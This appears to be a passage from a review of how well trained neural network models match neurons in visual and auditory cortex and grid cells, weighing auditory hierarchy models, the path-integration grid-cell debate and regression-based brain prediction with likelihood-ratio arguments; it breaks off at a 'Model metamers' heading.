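Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, compared the selectivity of neurons in the macaque's visual cortex with that of a digital twin, a model that predicts the neurons' responses. They measured the skewness of each neuron's responses, which is high for a neuron that responds strongly to only a few images. They computed it from recordings and from the twin's responses to 1.2 million photographs. The two values had a correlation of 0.54 in the primary visual cortex and 0.66 in V4. These correlations are moderate, partly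 because the recorded values come from only 75 images in the primary visual cortex and 150 in V4. The analysis left out every neuron that the twin predicted poorly, which was 2% of neurons in the primary visual cortex and 48% in V4.

Karantzas and colleagues found that many neurons fire at a moderate rate without a stimulus. One kind of image raises this rate, and another, equally specific kind lowers it. For such a neuron, ignoring the sign of a match would confuse the feature that excites it with the one that suppresses it.

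*Integrative characterization of the topography of V4 neural codes using deep learning* (2025) tests a digital twin of V4 with shapes and textures that physiologists had shown to V4 neurons. It scales each stimulus to the unit's receptive field, as physiologists do. Pospisil and colleagues had used one size for all units, though they found that larger shapes made little difference.

The internal units of a digital twin are not assigned to particular neurons, and predicting recordings well does not determine their tuning. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) compares twins of the mouse's primary visual cortex that have different architectures but the same training goal, and reports that the distributions of tuning among their internal units differ. A researcher who matches such units to neurons should therefore test several architectures before attributing the match to the training goal.

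In hearing research, recent studies have focused on predicting neural responses. *Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex* used the units of speech recognition networks to predict recordings from squirrel monkeys. For most recording sites, the most predictive layers did better than a spectrotemporal receptive field (STRF) model. Each prediction combines many units over a stretch of time, so it can succeed even if no single unit is tuned like a neuron.

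Parida, Wingert and colleagues (2026), in *A low-dimensional, generalizable encoding manifold for auditory cortex*, trained a single network, ACNet, on the responses of more than 3,000 neurons in the ferret's auditory cortex to 42 hours of natural sound. ACNet's activity became sparser from layer to layer, as in the auditory cortex, although the goal of training was to predict the neurons' responses, not to make activity sparse. This is weaker evidence about the origin of cortical tuning than a similar result in Singer's network would be, because ACNet learned from cortical responses, which may already have been sparse.

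## Matching changes from one processing stage to the next

Researchers can also test whether tuning changes from one model layer to the next as it does along the auditory pathway. They have done this with two models of hearing, one with two layers that learned from natural sounds and one with six layers of spiking units whose task was to recognise words in noise.

### When a trend is a stronger test

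In the cat, the average best modulation rate falls from about 30 cycles per second in the thalamus to about 16 in the cortex. A model with best rates of 60 and 32 in its two layers doesn't match either value, but its rates fall by the same factor. Its rates might be too high because its time grid is finer, or because it was trained on speech and not on the sounds cats hear. Such causes often shift the rates in every layer by a similar factor, which cancels out when the layers are compared with each other.

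To match a trend, a later model layer has to differ from an earlier one in the same way that the later brain station differs from the earlier station. Checking for this also reveals some accidental matches, such as a model layer that resembles the cortex no more than it resembles the midbrain.

With only two stages, agreement in direction is weak evidence. Few quantities stay exactly level from one stage to the next, so a model unrelated to the brain has about an even chance of matching the direction of change. Four stages can be ranked by a property in 24 orders, but the probability of a chance match is 1 in 24 only if every order is equally likely. If a model repeats the same operation at every step, a property that rises once will keep rising, and four stages in the right order are hardly better evidence than two. In that case, the size of the change and which properties change are more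 informative.

Some trends arise in almost any layered model, because a unit that pools the outputs of several others tends to respond to a wider range of sounds than each of them does. Measuring an untrained or differently arranged network shows whether pooling explains a trend. In DeepSpeech2, integration windows lengthened across layers only after training, so pooling alone does not explain the lengthening.

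### A two-layer model of natural sounds

Młynarski and McDermott wanted to find out what combinations of simple sound patterns a brain might represent. The first layer of their model has 128 spectrotemporal kernels, each about 200 milliseconds long. The model rebuilds a cochleagram by adding copies of these kernels at different times and strengths:

$$\hat x_f(t)=\sum_{i=1}^{128}(\phi_{i,f}*s_i)(t).$$

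Here $\phi_{i,f}$ is the part of kernel $i$ in frequency channel $f$, and $s_i(t)$ is the kernel's activation, which cannot be negative. The star stands for convolution, which places a copy of the kernel wherever its activation is above zero. Training lowers the cost

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{f,t}\big(\hat x_f(t)-x_f(t)\big)^2+\sum_{i,t}\frac{s_i(t)}{\lambda_i},$$

where $x_f(t)$ is the true cochleagram and $\sigma^2$ the assumed noise. As in Olshausen and Field's model, the two terms are the reconstruction error and a penalty on activity. The penalty is the same for every kernel at this point because all the $\lambda_i$ equal 1.

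The activations still follow patterns. When the same person says "one" twice, the same kernels become active in roughly the same sequence, though their exact strengths differ. A vowel activates many harmonic kernels together. The 100 units of the second model layer describe such patterns by changing how strongly the model expects each kernel to be active:

$$\lambda_i(t)=\exp\Big(\rho_i+\sum_{j=1}^{100}(B_{ij}*v_j)(t)\Big).$$

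The activation of second-layer unit $j$ is $v_j$, the weights $B_{ij}$ determine how it raises or lowers the expected strength of kernel $i$ over time, and $\rho_i$ is a baseline. Because a unit sets expected rather than exact strengths, it can respond similarly to both utterances of "one". Młynarski and McDermott finished training the first layer before starting the second. In pilot runs they also tried an ordinary sparse code as the second layer, but it did not find comparable structure.

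One version of the model was trained on speech and another on environmental sounds and animal calls. Both learned kernels for single harmonics and for clicks. Only the speech version learned kernels for stacks of harmonics, while the other learned kernels for hisses and other noise-like patterns. The kernels in the first layer therefore depend on the training sounds, whereas sparse codes for images yield similar edge-like patterns from many kinds of photograph.

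### Two trends and two biological steps

To compare their model with the cat, Młynarski and McDermott used the kernels as the receptive fields of the first model layer and averages of generated sounds as those of the second. The second-layer fields had slower modulations in time and coarser ones across frequency, just as cortical neurons prefer slower and coarser modulations than thalamic neurons do. The FSI, computed from 25 excerpts per unit, was much lower in the second model layer. They compared this drop with a different biological step, from the middle layers of the cat's cortex to the layers above and below.

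They used two steps because they knew of no study that had compared the FSI between thalamus and cortex, but this choice makes agreement easier. If each direction of change had an even chance of matching, both properties would match a single fixed step one time in four. If each property can be compared with either of two steps, the chance that both match at least one step rises to nine in sixteen.

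The two trends are also not independent, because pooling can produce both. Młynarski and McDermott attribute the lower FSI to pooling, since a second-layer unit can respond when any of the kernels it pools appears in the sound. In the earlier calculation, a unit that responds equally to four unrelated patterns has an FSI of only 0.5. Młynarski and McDermott suggest that pooling may also contribute to the slower modulations.

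This contribution could be large. The average generated sound is a sum of kernels, each smeared over the period in which the unit makes it likely. If a kernel's probability follows a bell curve over time with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, the smearing leaves 82% of a modulation at 5 cycles per second but only 4% of one at 20. A unit that pools fast kernels can therefore have a slow receptive field. A cortical neuron that tolerates small shifts in timing would have a smeared STRF for the same reason, so the resemblance may well be real. But a second layer with random weights might show it too. Repeating the analysis with such a layer would show how much of the trend depends on what the model learned from natural sounds.

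Młynarski and McDermott suggest that some principles of the auditory hierarchy may come from the statistics of natural sounds and from design choices like those in their model. They do not propose a detailed correspondence between the model's layers and particular parts of the brain.

### Opponent units, an untested prediction

The model's main purpose was to predict tuning that physiologists had not yet seen. Many second-layer units raise the expected strength of one group of kernels and lower that of another. One such unit signals more clicks and less of a steady harmonic sound. Another activates positively when voicing begins and negatively when it ends. Młynarski and McDermott call these units opponent, and knew of no similar tuning in the auditory system. They compare the units' behavior to effects in vision such as cross-orientation inhibition, in which a line at one angle suppresses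 a neuron's response to a line at another.

To check that the groupings were not arbitrary, they described every kernel by its frequency, timing and two modulation rates, then measured how widely each group's kernels were spread. Kernels that an opponent unit pooled with the same sign were more alike than randomly chosen kernels. The spread was larger when both signs were included, so the two groups differed from each other. This held on all four measures and for both sets of training sounds.

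Młynarski and McDermott presume that a unit opposes two groups because they rarely occur together in natural sounds. Physiologists could look for a neuron that is excited by one kind of pattern and suppressed by a clearly different kind that rarely occurs with it. Inhibition beside the neuron's preferred frequency would not be enough, since ordinary STRFs already show that.

Mukherjee and colleagues point out that the neurons they recorded in the ferret's secondary auditory cortex combine features with positive and negative weights, much like these units. They did not examine whether the combinations match features of natural sounds, so the prediction remains untested. The closest parallel comes from vision, where Karantzas and colleagues found neurons that are excited by one kind of image and suppressed by another.

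### Six layers of spiking units

In *Spiking network optimized for word recognition in noise predicts auditory system hierarchy*, Khatami and Escabí (2020) compared a spiking network with four stations of the auditory pathway. The network has six layers, one for each main structure they count between the cochlea and the cortex. Incoming spikes raise or lower each unit's simulated voltage, which leaks away with a certain time constant. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the unit fires and the voltage returns to its resting level.

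The network had to identify spoken digits, from "zero" to "nine", in a babble of other voices. Eight men each said every digit ten times, giving 800 recordings. The babble's power ranged from about three times that of the word to a hundredth of it. A simple statistical classifier chose the most probable digit from the spikes of the last model layer. Khatami and Escabí kept the classifier separate so that it would add no further sound processing.

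They let three properties vary from layer to layer, each by a constant factor:

$$\tau_l=\tau_1\,\alpha^{\,l-1},\qquad \sigma_l=\sigma_1\,\gamma^{\,l-1},\qquad N_l=N_1\,\lambda^{\,l-1}.$$

In model layer $l$, $\tau_l$ is the time constant, $\sigma_l$ is the width of the connections across frequency, and $N_l$ is the threshold in standard deviations of the voltage. Three factors set how much these change from one layer to the next. Khatami and Escabí tried all 1,440 combinations of the factors on a grid and kept the one that identified the most digits. The best network had $\alpha=1.9$, $\gamma=1.0$ and $\lambda=1.0$, so its time constants nearly double at every step and grow 25-fold overall, while connection width and threshold stay the same. The best factors changed little with the amount of noise.

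Khatami and Escabí then played ripples to the network, estimated each unit's STRF and compared the results with published recordings from cats:

| | Auditory nerve | Midbrain | Thalamus | Cortex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons recorded | 227 | 125 | 88 | 83 |
| Test sound | White noise | Faster ripples | Slower ripples | Slower ripples |
| Mean integration time (ms) | 0.9 | 4.5 | 11.8 | 19.2 |

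Integration times and delays grow steadily in both the network and the cat, while bandwidth increases only slightly. Integration time rises 21-fold from nerve to cortex, close to the 25-fold rise in the network's time constants. (A time constant describes one unit, whereas an integration time reflects everything up to that stage, so the two figures need not be equal.)

The agreement is looser for single steps. Integration time grows by a factor of 2.6 from midbrain to thalamus and 1.6 from thalamus to cortex. Khatami and Escabí put the growth from nerve to midbrain at 1.7 per step, which assumes three steps. But they list three structures between nerve and midbrain, which makes four steps and a factor of 1.5. The network cannot reproduce these differences because its integration time grows by the same factor at every step.

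Some of the rise in the cat may come from the test sounds. Khatami and Escabí explain in the guide to their data, *Spiking auditory network model and spectro-temporal receptive fields*, that the midbrain ripples contained faster modulations than those used in the thalamus and cortex, up to 750 cycles per second in one case. Slower ripples reveal less fine detail and can make a receptive field look longer. The comparison between thalamus and cortex is the most reliable, because both sets of recordings come from one study that used the same kind of ripple.

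### What was built in and what was free

Khatami and Escabí left only the three factors free to vary. They set the first model layer to imitate the auditory nerve, with a time constant of 0.4 milliseconds, connections about a sixth of an octave wide and a low threshold. They also gave all connections a bell-shaped profile centred on the unit's frequency. They made inhibition 1.5 times as broad as excitation, 1.5 times as long-lasting and two thirds as strong, because these values produced realistic receptive fields. The first layer's likeness to the nerve, the inhibition in the STRFs and the smoothness of the trend therefore result from how they set up the model and are not findings.

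Even the direction of the trend was partly settled in advance. The search grid varied the time-constant factor from 0.9 to 2.3, which allowed hardly any shortening, although Khatami and Escabí had chosen this range after preliminary tests. Words can also be recognised from slow changes in sound, so a network that starts with nerve-like time constants can improve much more by slowing down than by speeding up. The amount of slowing is more informative than its direction, since the search could have produced a total increase of 1.6-fold or 64-fold.

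In a control network with all three factors set to 1, integration times stayed level from the first model layer to the last, so the lengthening in the best network comes from the factor of 1.9 and not from having six layers. Bandwidths still widened, as they did in the best network and in the cat, because spreading signals to neighbouring frequencies at every step broadens tuning even when each spread is equally wide. The match in bandwidth is therefore not evidence that the auditory pathway is arranged for recognising words.

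The control network was 25.7 percentage points less accurate at identifying digits on average, and the difference built up gradually. With moderate noise, accuracy rose by 15.5 points between the first and last layers of the best network but fell by 19.8 points in the control. The slower units filtered out the rapid fluctuations caused by vocal fold vibration, along with much of the babble, and kept the slower changes that distinguish words.

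This explains why slowing helps with words, but not why a cat's pathway slows down, since that pathway also has to support other tasks such as judging pitch and locating sounds. Khatami and Escabí note that these tasks may need the fast detail their network discards. Training the same network on pitch and location tasks would show whether the factor of 1.9 is specific to recognition.

### Replacing the network with its own receptive fields

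Khatami and Escabí also tested how much of the network's performance its STRFs could explain. They fitted the STRF of each unit in the last model layer with a smooth formula, which captured 99% of its variance on average, and built a single-layer network from the fitted STRFs. Each new unit applied its filter to the cochleagram and produced random spikes at the resulting rate. The new network had nearly the same STRFs as the original and the same average firing rate, but no intermediate layers.

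The first version correctly identified 21.7 percentage points fewer digits than the original. A second version, whose units also set negative filter outputs to zero, did better but still averaged 7 points below the original. This gap widened from 3.1 points in the quietest babble (82.5% versus 85.6%) to 13.8 points in the loudest (44.6% versus 58.4%).

Two networks can thus have almost identical STRFs and perform differently, especially when the task is hard. Khatami and Escabí knew both networks completely, so their demonstration is cleaner than any comparison with neurons could be.

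Khatami and Escabí attribute the remaining gap to the sequence of nonlinear steps in the original, but the replacement differed in other ways too. It produced spikes at random, whereas the original's spikes depended on a voltage with only a little added noise. Its filters were also derived from ripples, and the original units might have different STRFs for speech in babble. In the first version, they also had to add a constant to every firing rate because rates cannot be negative, so some of the spikes had nothing to do with the word. Testing a replacement with filters fitted to noisy speech and spikes as reliable as the original's would show how much of the 7 points comes from the missing layers.

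### Selectivity that falls in one model and rises in the other

Khatami and Escabí report that selectivity increases along their network, whereas Młynarski and McDermott found that it decreases. The results do not conflict because the studies measured different things. Młynarski and McDermott computed the FSI, which measures how closely the sounds that drive a unit resemble one another. Khatami and Escabí counted spikes and calculated how much information about the sound each spike carried.

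In the best spiking network, later units fired less and carried less information per second, but each spike carried more information. For example, an early unit might fire 100 spikes per second and carry 100 bits, while a late unit fires 20 spikes and carries 40 bits, twice as much per spike. These figures don't show whether the sounds that preceded the late unit's spikes were similar to each other.

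One also cannot infer the FSI from the lower firing rate. Later units in the spiking network fire less because their voltage changes more slowly and takes longer to build up again after each spike. This can remove spikes that follow good matches to the STRF as well as poor ones. A higher threshold would raise the FSI by removing spikes that follow poor matches, but the thresholds are the same in every layer.

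The models also differ in which inputs their units can combine. Khatami and Escabí restricted each unit in the spiking network to input from nearby frequencies, while a second-layer unit in Młynarski and McDermott's model can pool dozens of kernels from anywhere in the cochleagram. The FSI might therefore fall in one model and not in the other even if both were measured the same way. The code for the spiking network is public, so a researcher could check that model by computing the FSI of its units from their responses to ripples.

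### Recent recordings from primary and secondary cortex

Both models leave open what happens beyond the primary auditory cortex. In 2025, Mukherjee and colleagues published some of the missing data, from recordings of 31 neurons in the ferret's primary area and 31 in a secondary area. The secondary neurons had more complicated STRFs, with an average of 3.7 separable patterns needed to describe most of each one, compared with 3.0 in the primary area. When the researchers sorted the neurons by receptive field, a group with faster, narrower tuning came mostly from the primary area, and two groups with slower, broader tuning came mostly from the secondary area. Młynarski and McDermott's model changes in the same direction, so the step from primary to secondary cortex is a third biological step that it could represent.

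The difference in complexity may partly reflect differences between animals, because all the primary neurons came from one ferret and the secondary ones from three. The secondary STRFs may also look more complicated because they are noisier. The models predicted secondary neurons less well, with a typical similarity between predicted and actual responses to speech of about 0.40, compared with 0.56 in the primary area. Using simulated primary cortex as the input improved predictions very little, with a median gain in similarity of 0.0005 for speech.

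Sabat and colleagues provide firmer evidence that integration lengthens beyond the primary area. In their first experiment, the median window was 1.7 times as long outside the primary area as inside it, and windows grew by about a quarter with each millimetre of distance. The increase appeared for ferret calls, speech and music. In a second experiment, which used different ferrets and electrodes that reached all cortical layers, the ratio was about 1.8. These results are encouraging for Khatami and Escabí's rule, which would predict 1.9 if extended by one step, though the species and the definition of the window differ.

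In the second experiment, windows also barely changed between cortical layers. Those in the deep layers were about 5 milliseconds shorter than the others. Signals pass through several synapses within a patch of cortex, so integration time evidently does not lengthen at every synapse. A modeller who compares model layers with the brain has to decide whether each one stands for a region or a cortical layer, and the two choices lead to different predictions about integration time. The finding also bears on Młynarski and McDermott's use of cortical layers for the FSI. If their second model layer stood for the cortical layers outside the middle ones, one would expect slower tuning in those outer layers, but the ferret windows show little sign of it. This evidence is indirect, because a neuron's integration window is not the same as its preferred modulation rate.

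In the preprint of *Neurons in auditory cortex integrate information within constrained temporal windows* (2025), Sabat and colleagues argue that a hierarchy does not inevitably produce longer windows. As evidence, they cite the cortical layers and recurrent networks whose windows are similar in every layer, including some networks trained on difficult hearing tasks. A model that reproduces the lengthening therefore matches the auditory cortex in a way that some layered models do not.

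DeepSpeech2 passes that test but fails a related one, because the windows in its later layers lengthen when speech slows down. Sabat and colleagues played stretched and compressed speech and ferret calls to ferrets and looked for the same effect in 117 neurons. They chose neurons in the non-primary cortex, where they thought the effect was most likely. The neurons' windows were about 12% longer for stretched sounds but also 8% longer for compressed ones, and the overall effect of speed was not statistically significant.

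## Whether a match shows that the model computes as the brain does

Some models of hearing reproduce the shape of cortical receptive fields, and some also reproduce the way integration times lengthen from stage to stage. It is tempting to conclude that such a model computes as the brain does. The argument has two premises:

1. The model's units are tuned like the neurons.
2. Such tuning would be unlikely unless the model and the brain shared an objective or a mechanism.

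The model and the brain therefore probably share an objective, meaning something that both have been shaped to do well, such as predicting the next moment of sound. They could still achieve it by different mechanisms.

### The second premise as a likelihood ratio

Let $M$ be the observation that units match neurons, $H$ the hypothesis that the brain has the model's objective, and $R$ the hypothesis that it has a rival one. By Bayes' rule,

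$$\frac{P(H\mid M)}{P(R\mid M)}=\frac{P(M\mid H)}{P(M\mid R)}\times\frac{P(H)}{P(R)}.$$

The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how far the match should shift our opinion. Suppose we expect a match with probability 0.9 if the brain has the model's objective and 0.6 if it has a rival objective. The ratio is then only 1.5 to 1, which raises a prior probability of 50% for the model's objective to 60%, and one of 20% to 27%. A probability as high as 0.6 under a rival objective is realistic in hearing, where sparse coding, sustained firing and prediction all yield receptive fields somewhat like those of neurons.

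Trying many designs weakens the evidence further. Suppose a single design matches with probability 0.3 under $H$ and 0.1 under $R$, a ratio of 3. A researcher who tries 20 independent designs and reports the best one will find a match with probability 0.999 under $H$ and 0.88 under $R$. The ratio is then about 1.1, but readers who see only the successful design can't tell that it has fallen from 3.

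### Grid cells and path integration

The longest argument over the second premise concerns grid cells. These neurons are in the medial entorhinal cortex, which sends input to the hippocampus. As an animal moves around a room, each grid cell fires at many places, regularly spaced in a hexagonal lattice. Physiologists link these cells to path integration, in which an animal tracks its position by adding up its own movements. Place cells, which are in the hippocampus, fire at one or a few places with no regular spacing.

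In 2018 two groups trained recurrent networks to work out their position from their velocity. Cueva and Wei found units whose activity formed lattices, though mostly square ones. Banino and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind reported hexagonal ones, and DeepMind wrote that grid-like units had "spontaneously emerged". In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023), Sorscher, Mel and colleagues checked Banino and colleagues' units with the grid score, which measures how well a map of a unit's activity matches itself when rotated by 60 degrees. The units scored no higher than smoothed random noise. Sorscher and colleagues got much more regular hexagonal lattices from a simpler network whose activations could not be negative.

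To find out how often this happens, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks to track position in a simulated arena 2.2 metres wide. They varied the architecture, the activation function, the training procedure and how the network had to report its position. Most networks learned the task, with an error below 10 centimetres, but few had even one unit with a grid score above 0.8, a lenient test that some units pass without having a lattice.

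The share of networks with grid-like units depends on which designs one includes, so it is not itself a likelihood. Schaeffer and colleagues searched mostly around settings already known to produce grids, so a broader search would probably have found a smaller share. Their more useful result is that the form of the output mattered. Networks whose outputs gave position as coordinates, or each responded in a simple bell-shaped patch, did not develop grids. The networks that did had outputs with an excitatory centre and an inhibitory surround.

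### How the training target produces the lattice

Each output of such a network stands for a place cell with a preferred location. The target for its activation at distance $d$ from that location is

$$f(d)=\alpha_E\,e^{-d^2/2\sigma_E^2}-\alpha_I\,e^{-d^2/2\sigma_I^2},$$

where $\alpha_E$ and $\sigma_E$ are the height and width of the excitation, and $\alpha_I$ and $\sigma_I$ those of the inhibition. One can describe any map of activity as a sum of waves across the arena. In two dimensions, waves of spatial frequency $k$ contribute to the targets with a power proportional to

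$$\left(\alpha_E\sigma_E^2\,e^{-\sigma_E^2k^2/2}-\alpha_I\sigma_I^2\,e^{-\sigma_I^2k^2/2}\right)^2.$$

According to the theory of Sorscher and colleagues, hidden units favour the waves with the most power. Without inhibition, power is greatest at $k=0$, which corresponds to uniform activity with no lattice. If the inhibition is twice as wide as the excitation and a quarter as high, the two cancel at $k=0$, and power peaks at about $k=0.96/\sigma_E$ in every direction. Three waves with this $k$, at 60 degrees to each other, add up to a hexagonal lattice, and the theory explains why non-negative activations favour that combination.

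Excitation and inhibition have to be closely balanced. If inhibition is as high as excitation, uniform activity has about 100 times as much power as the waves at the peak. Schaeffer and colleagues found that several papers described equal heights, but the papers' code used a "difference of softmaxes", which scales excitation and inhibition so that they cancel overall. In a dense search of ordinary differences of bell curves near that balance, one run out of 1,086, with excitation 3.57 times as high as inhibition, produced better grids than the difference of softmaxes. Two runs with the same settings but different random starting weights did poorly.

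The peak frequency depends on $\sigma_E$, so the researcher's choice of target width sets the spacing of the grid. Rats have several groups of grid cells, called modules, each with its own spacing, but nearly all of these networks developed only one module. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the outputs several patches of various widths, as real place cells have, the networks tracked position equally well but the grids disappeared.

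Training on these targets also produces grids in networks that don't perform path integration. One of the three architectures in which Sorscher and colleagues found hexagonal grids is a feedforward network that receives place-cell activity but no velocity. If the target produces grids with or without path integration, the grids provide little evidence about whether path integration is the objective, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

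### The reply and the answer to it

Sorscher and colleagues replied that their theory already predicted which settings should work. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, describe the reply and answer it. They say they never objected to the tuning of settings as such, which all deep learning requires. Their objection was that researchers had chosen an implausible target because it produced grids, and had then presented the grids as a result of path integration. (The front page of the 2023 paper by Sorscher and colleagues does call centre-surround outputs essential, though its highlights mention only path integration and non-negative firing.)

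Two of the disagreements were factual. The reply showed grids across target widths from 11 to 13 centimetres. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated their wider search, from 8 to 20 centimetres, with networks as large as those in the reply, and again found that grids depended heavily on the width. The reply also came with code that produced square lattices from plain bell-shaped targets. These lattices depended on silencing half the units at random during training, and on particular learning rates and optimisers. Without these conditions, the lattices vanished but the network still tracked its position.

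Both results are compatible with the theory about waves, which specifies when a target favours a lattice, but they weaken the claim that path integration by itself leads to grid cells. *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* (Pettersen, Schøyen and colleagues, 2025) adds another counterexample, a network that path-integrates with units resembling place cells and border cells (neurons that fire along walls) and has no grid-like units.

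The results of newer models still depend on their settings. In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026), every random start produced some units with periodic fields. But one change to the model cut the number of grid-like units from 58 to 3, and another removed them all, though place-like units remained.

### Several properties at once

Defenders of the approach have a good answer, which is to require an objective to explain more than the hexagons. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reviews two decades of theory, and members of both camps read its drafts. It lists four properties: the hexagonal lattice, modules whose cells have the same lattice shifted to different positions, the existence of several modules, and additional cells that respond to both a lattice and a heading direction.

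The shifted copies are the most revealing feature. If one grid cell in a module is active and the animal steps north, the cell whose lattice lies one step further north always becomes active next, no matter which of its many places the first cell was firing at. This makes path integration easy but is an inefficient way to encode position. Places one lattice period apart produce the same response in every cell of the module, so the other cells do not help distinguish them. Models that only encode position, without path integration, can produce hexagonal lattices, but these are rotated against each other by about 30 degrees, which physiologists do not observe.

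Dorrell and Whittington also computed the best code under four combinations of assumptions, with non-negative activity and few neurons:

| | Path integration not required | Path integration required |
|---|---|---|
| Linear measure of how well the code separates positions | Place cells | One grid module |
| Nonlinear measure | Cells with several scattered fields | Several grid modules |

A code keeps scoring higher on the linear measure as it pushes apart positions that are already easy to distinguish, but it scores higher on the nonlinear measure only when it separates positions that are still easy to confuse. Only one of the four combinations gives several aligned modules, so observing such modules rules out the other three, at least within this family of models. With plenty of neurons, all four give place cells, so the explanation also requires neurons to be scarce.

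A mismatch can exclude a model more firmly than a match can confirm one. Still, if a path-integrating objective gave aligned lattices with probability 0.8 and a pure position code did so with probability 0.02, alignment would favour the path-integrating objective by 40 to 1. Four independent properties that each favour an objective by 1.5 to 1 together favour it by about 5 to 1, but if a single design choice produces all four, they count as only one piece of evidence. In the grid-cell models, different assumptions explain the alignment and the number of modules, so the two findings are at least partly separate evidence.

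This case is stronger than the one from 2018, but narrower. Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models that derive several aligned modules, and both use a nonlinear measure that Dorrell and colleagues proposed. Schaeffer and colleagues, who criticized the earlier claims, built one of the two, a network with grid-like units. No model yet explains all four properties.

Even if a network's units match grid cells, its mechanism may differ from the brain's. Recordings suggest that cells tuned to both lattice and heading pass activity to grid cells whose lattices are shifted in the direction of that heading. Older hand-built models, known as continuous attractor models, update position in the same way. However, Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023), in *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells*, studied a trained network of the kind Sorscher and colleagues use and found that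 removing the most grid-like of its 4,096 units hurt path integration about as much as removing random units. Path integration nearly disappeared when they removed 200 of a group of 604 units whose activity mostly formed bands across the arena. The two groups shared 56 units, fewer than the 89 expected by chance.

In mice, by contrast, a genetic change that disrupted grid cells, but spared other spatially tuned neurons, impaired path integration. So the network has units tuned like grid cells and apparently performs the same task as the brain, but it tracks position in a different way.

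### Controls that raise the likelihood ratio

Researchers can rarely do much to raise the probability of a match under the favoured objective. They can usually find out more easily how often models with other objectives, or with none, also match. Suppose 9 of 10 networks with the favoured objective pass a test, and so do 6 of 10 rivals. If 8 of the first group and 1 of the second pass a harder test, the estimated ratio of pass rates rises from 1.5 to 8, although both estimates are rough with only ten networks of each kind.

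Untrained networks show what the architecture produces by itself. Pospisil and colleagues used one as a control for curvature tuning. Smoothed noise is a similar control for grid cells, and it was enough to overturn an early result.

A fair comparison gives **rival objectives** the same architecture, training data and amount of tuning as the favoured one. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) reports grid-like units in a feedforward network that navigates by vision and has no memory, so it cannot integrate its path. The lattice was hexagonal only with a low learning rate and strict limits on the size of each training step. A higher learning rate gave four-sided lattices. Here too, someone could have drawn a conclusion about the brain's objective from a lattice shape that came from the optimiser's settings.

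Training the same model on different sounds tests whether the match depends on the choice of sounds. If a model trained on artificial noise matches cortical neurons as well as one trained on speech and animal calls, the match is not evidence that the neurons are adapted to natural sounds. In Młynarski and McDermott's model, only the kernels that changed with the training sounds can be relevant to that claim.

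**Predictions made before the recording** are the best protection against trying designs until one fits. Continuous attractor models predicted that pairs of grid cells would keep the same relation to each other in every environment and behavioural state, and Schaeffer and colleagues point out that recordings later confirmed this. Pettersen and colleagues built a network whose place-like units had preferred locations that formed clusters in a hexagonal arrangement. This led them to look for clusters in recordings from mice, where they found preliminary signs of them. This example is weaker because the recordings already existed, but the researchers had not built the network to reproduce the clusters.

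Properties that the designer builds in, such as the nerve-like first layer of Khatami and Escabí's spiking network, would appear under any objective and have a ratio of exactly 1.

### Predicting brain responses by regression

Instead of comparing tuning, many researchers use regression to predict each brain response from a weighted sum of the model's units. This is a demanding test of prediction, but a model can pass it even if none of its units is tuned like the neuron. Suppose a neuron responds only to channel 1, and a model has one unit that computes $x_1+x_2$ and another that computes $x_1-x_2$. Half the sum of the two units predicts the neuron perfectly, though neither unit has the neuron's receptive field.

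In *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*, Tuckute, Feather and colleagues (2023) applied the method to 19 trained networks. Nine were public models built for tasks such as transcribing speech or separating sound sources. The researchers trained the other ten, using two architectures and several tasks. The brain data were functional MRI scans from two experiments, with 8 and 20 listeners, who all heard the same 165 two-second sounds. For each small volume of auditory cortex (a voxel), the researchers fitted the weights on 83 sounds and predicted the response to the other 82.

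The baseline was a bank of fixed spectrotemporal filters designed to imitate cortical tuning. Fifteen of the nineteen networks predicted the scans better than the filters did, including all ten that the researchers had trained. The other four, all public models, did worse than the filters, and some did much worse. These four perform their own tasks well, so skill at a hearing task does not guarantee a resemblance to the auditory cortex. Because the public models differ in so many ways, the study cannot show why those four did worse.

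How well the networks predicted brain responses depended on their training. When Tuckute and colleagues shuffled the learned weights within each model stage, every network predicted the responses less well than the filters did. In the trained networks that beat the filters, middle stages best predicted responses in the primary auditory cortex, and deeper stages best predicted those in the areas around it. Shuffling the weights also removed this order. Networks trained to recognise words or speakers in background noise predicted responses better than those trained on clean speech.

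These results support the idea that training on hearing tasks makes a network more like the cortex. They are less informative about which task shaped the cortex, because networks trained on words, speakers, everyday sounds and musical genres all beat the filters. The differences between tasks are more informative. Tuckute and colleagues used an earlier analysis that split the cortical responses into six components. Networks trained on speech tasks generally best predicted the speech-selective component, and those trained to label a wide range of everyday sounds and music best predicted the music-selective and pitch-selective components. Three of the tasks used the same recordings with different labels, so the sounds cannot explain the differences between those three. A network trained on all three together gave the best predictions overall.

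A second measure ranked the networks in much the same way. For each pair of sounds, it compares how similar the two responses are in the model with how similar they are in the brain. The two measures agreed less well about which model stage corresponds to which region ($r^2=0.21$). By either measure, even the best networks left part of the reliable response unexplained.

High scores can also have a cause other than similar computation. Nayebi and colleagues had reported that path-integrating networks predicted recordings from the mouse entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice did. Yet Schaeffer and colleagues found few grid-like units in such networks and only one spacing. They suspected that some networks simply offer the regression more varied activity to combine, and they measured this with the participation ratio,

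$$\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances of the network's activity along its main axes. Four equal variances give 4, while variances of 9, 1, 1 and 1 give 1.7. Networks with higher ratios had higher prediction scores, and Schaeffer and colleagues cite similar findings for monkey vision and human hearing. This is a correlation, and the brain's own activity may be highly varied, in which case variety would be part of a real resemblance. But it does mean that comparisons should include control models with equally varied activity.

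### Model metamers

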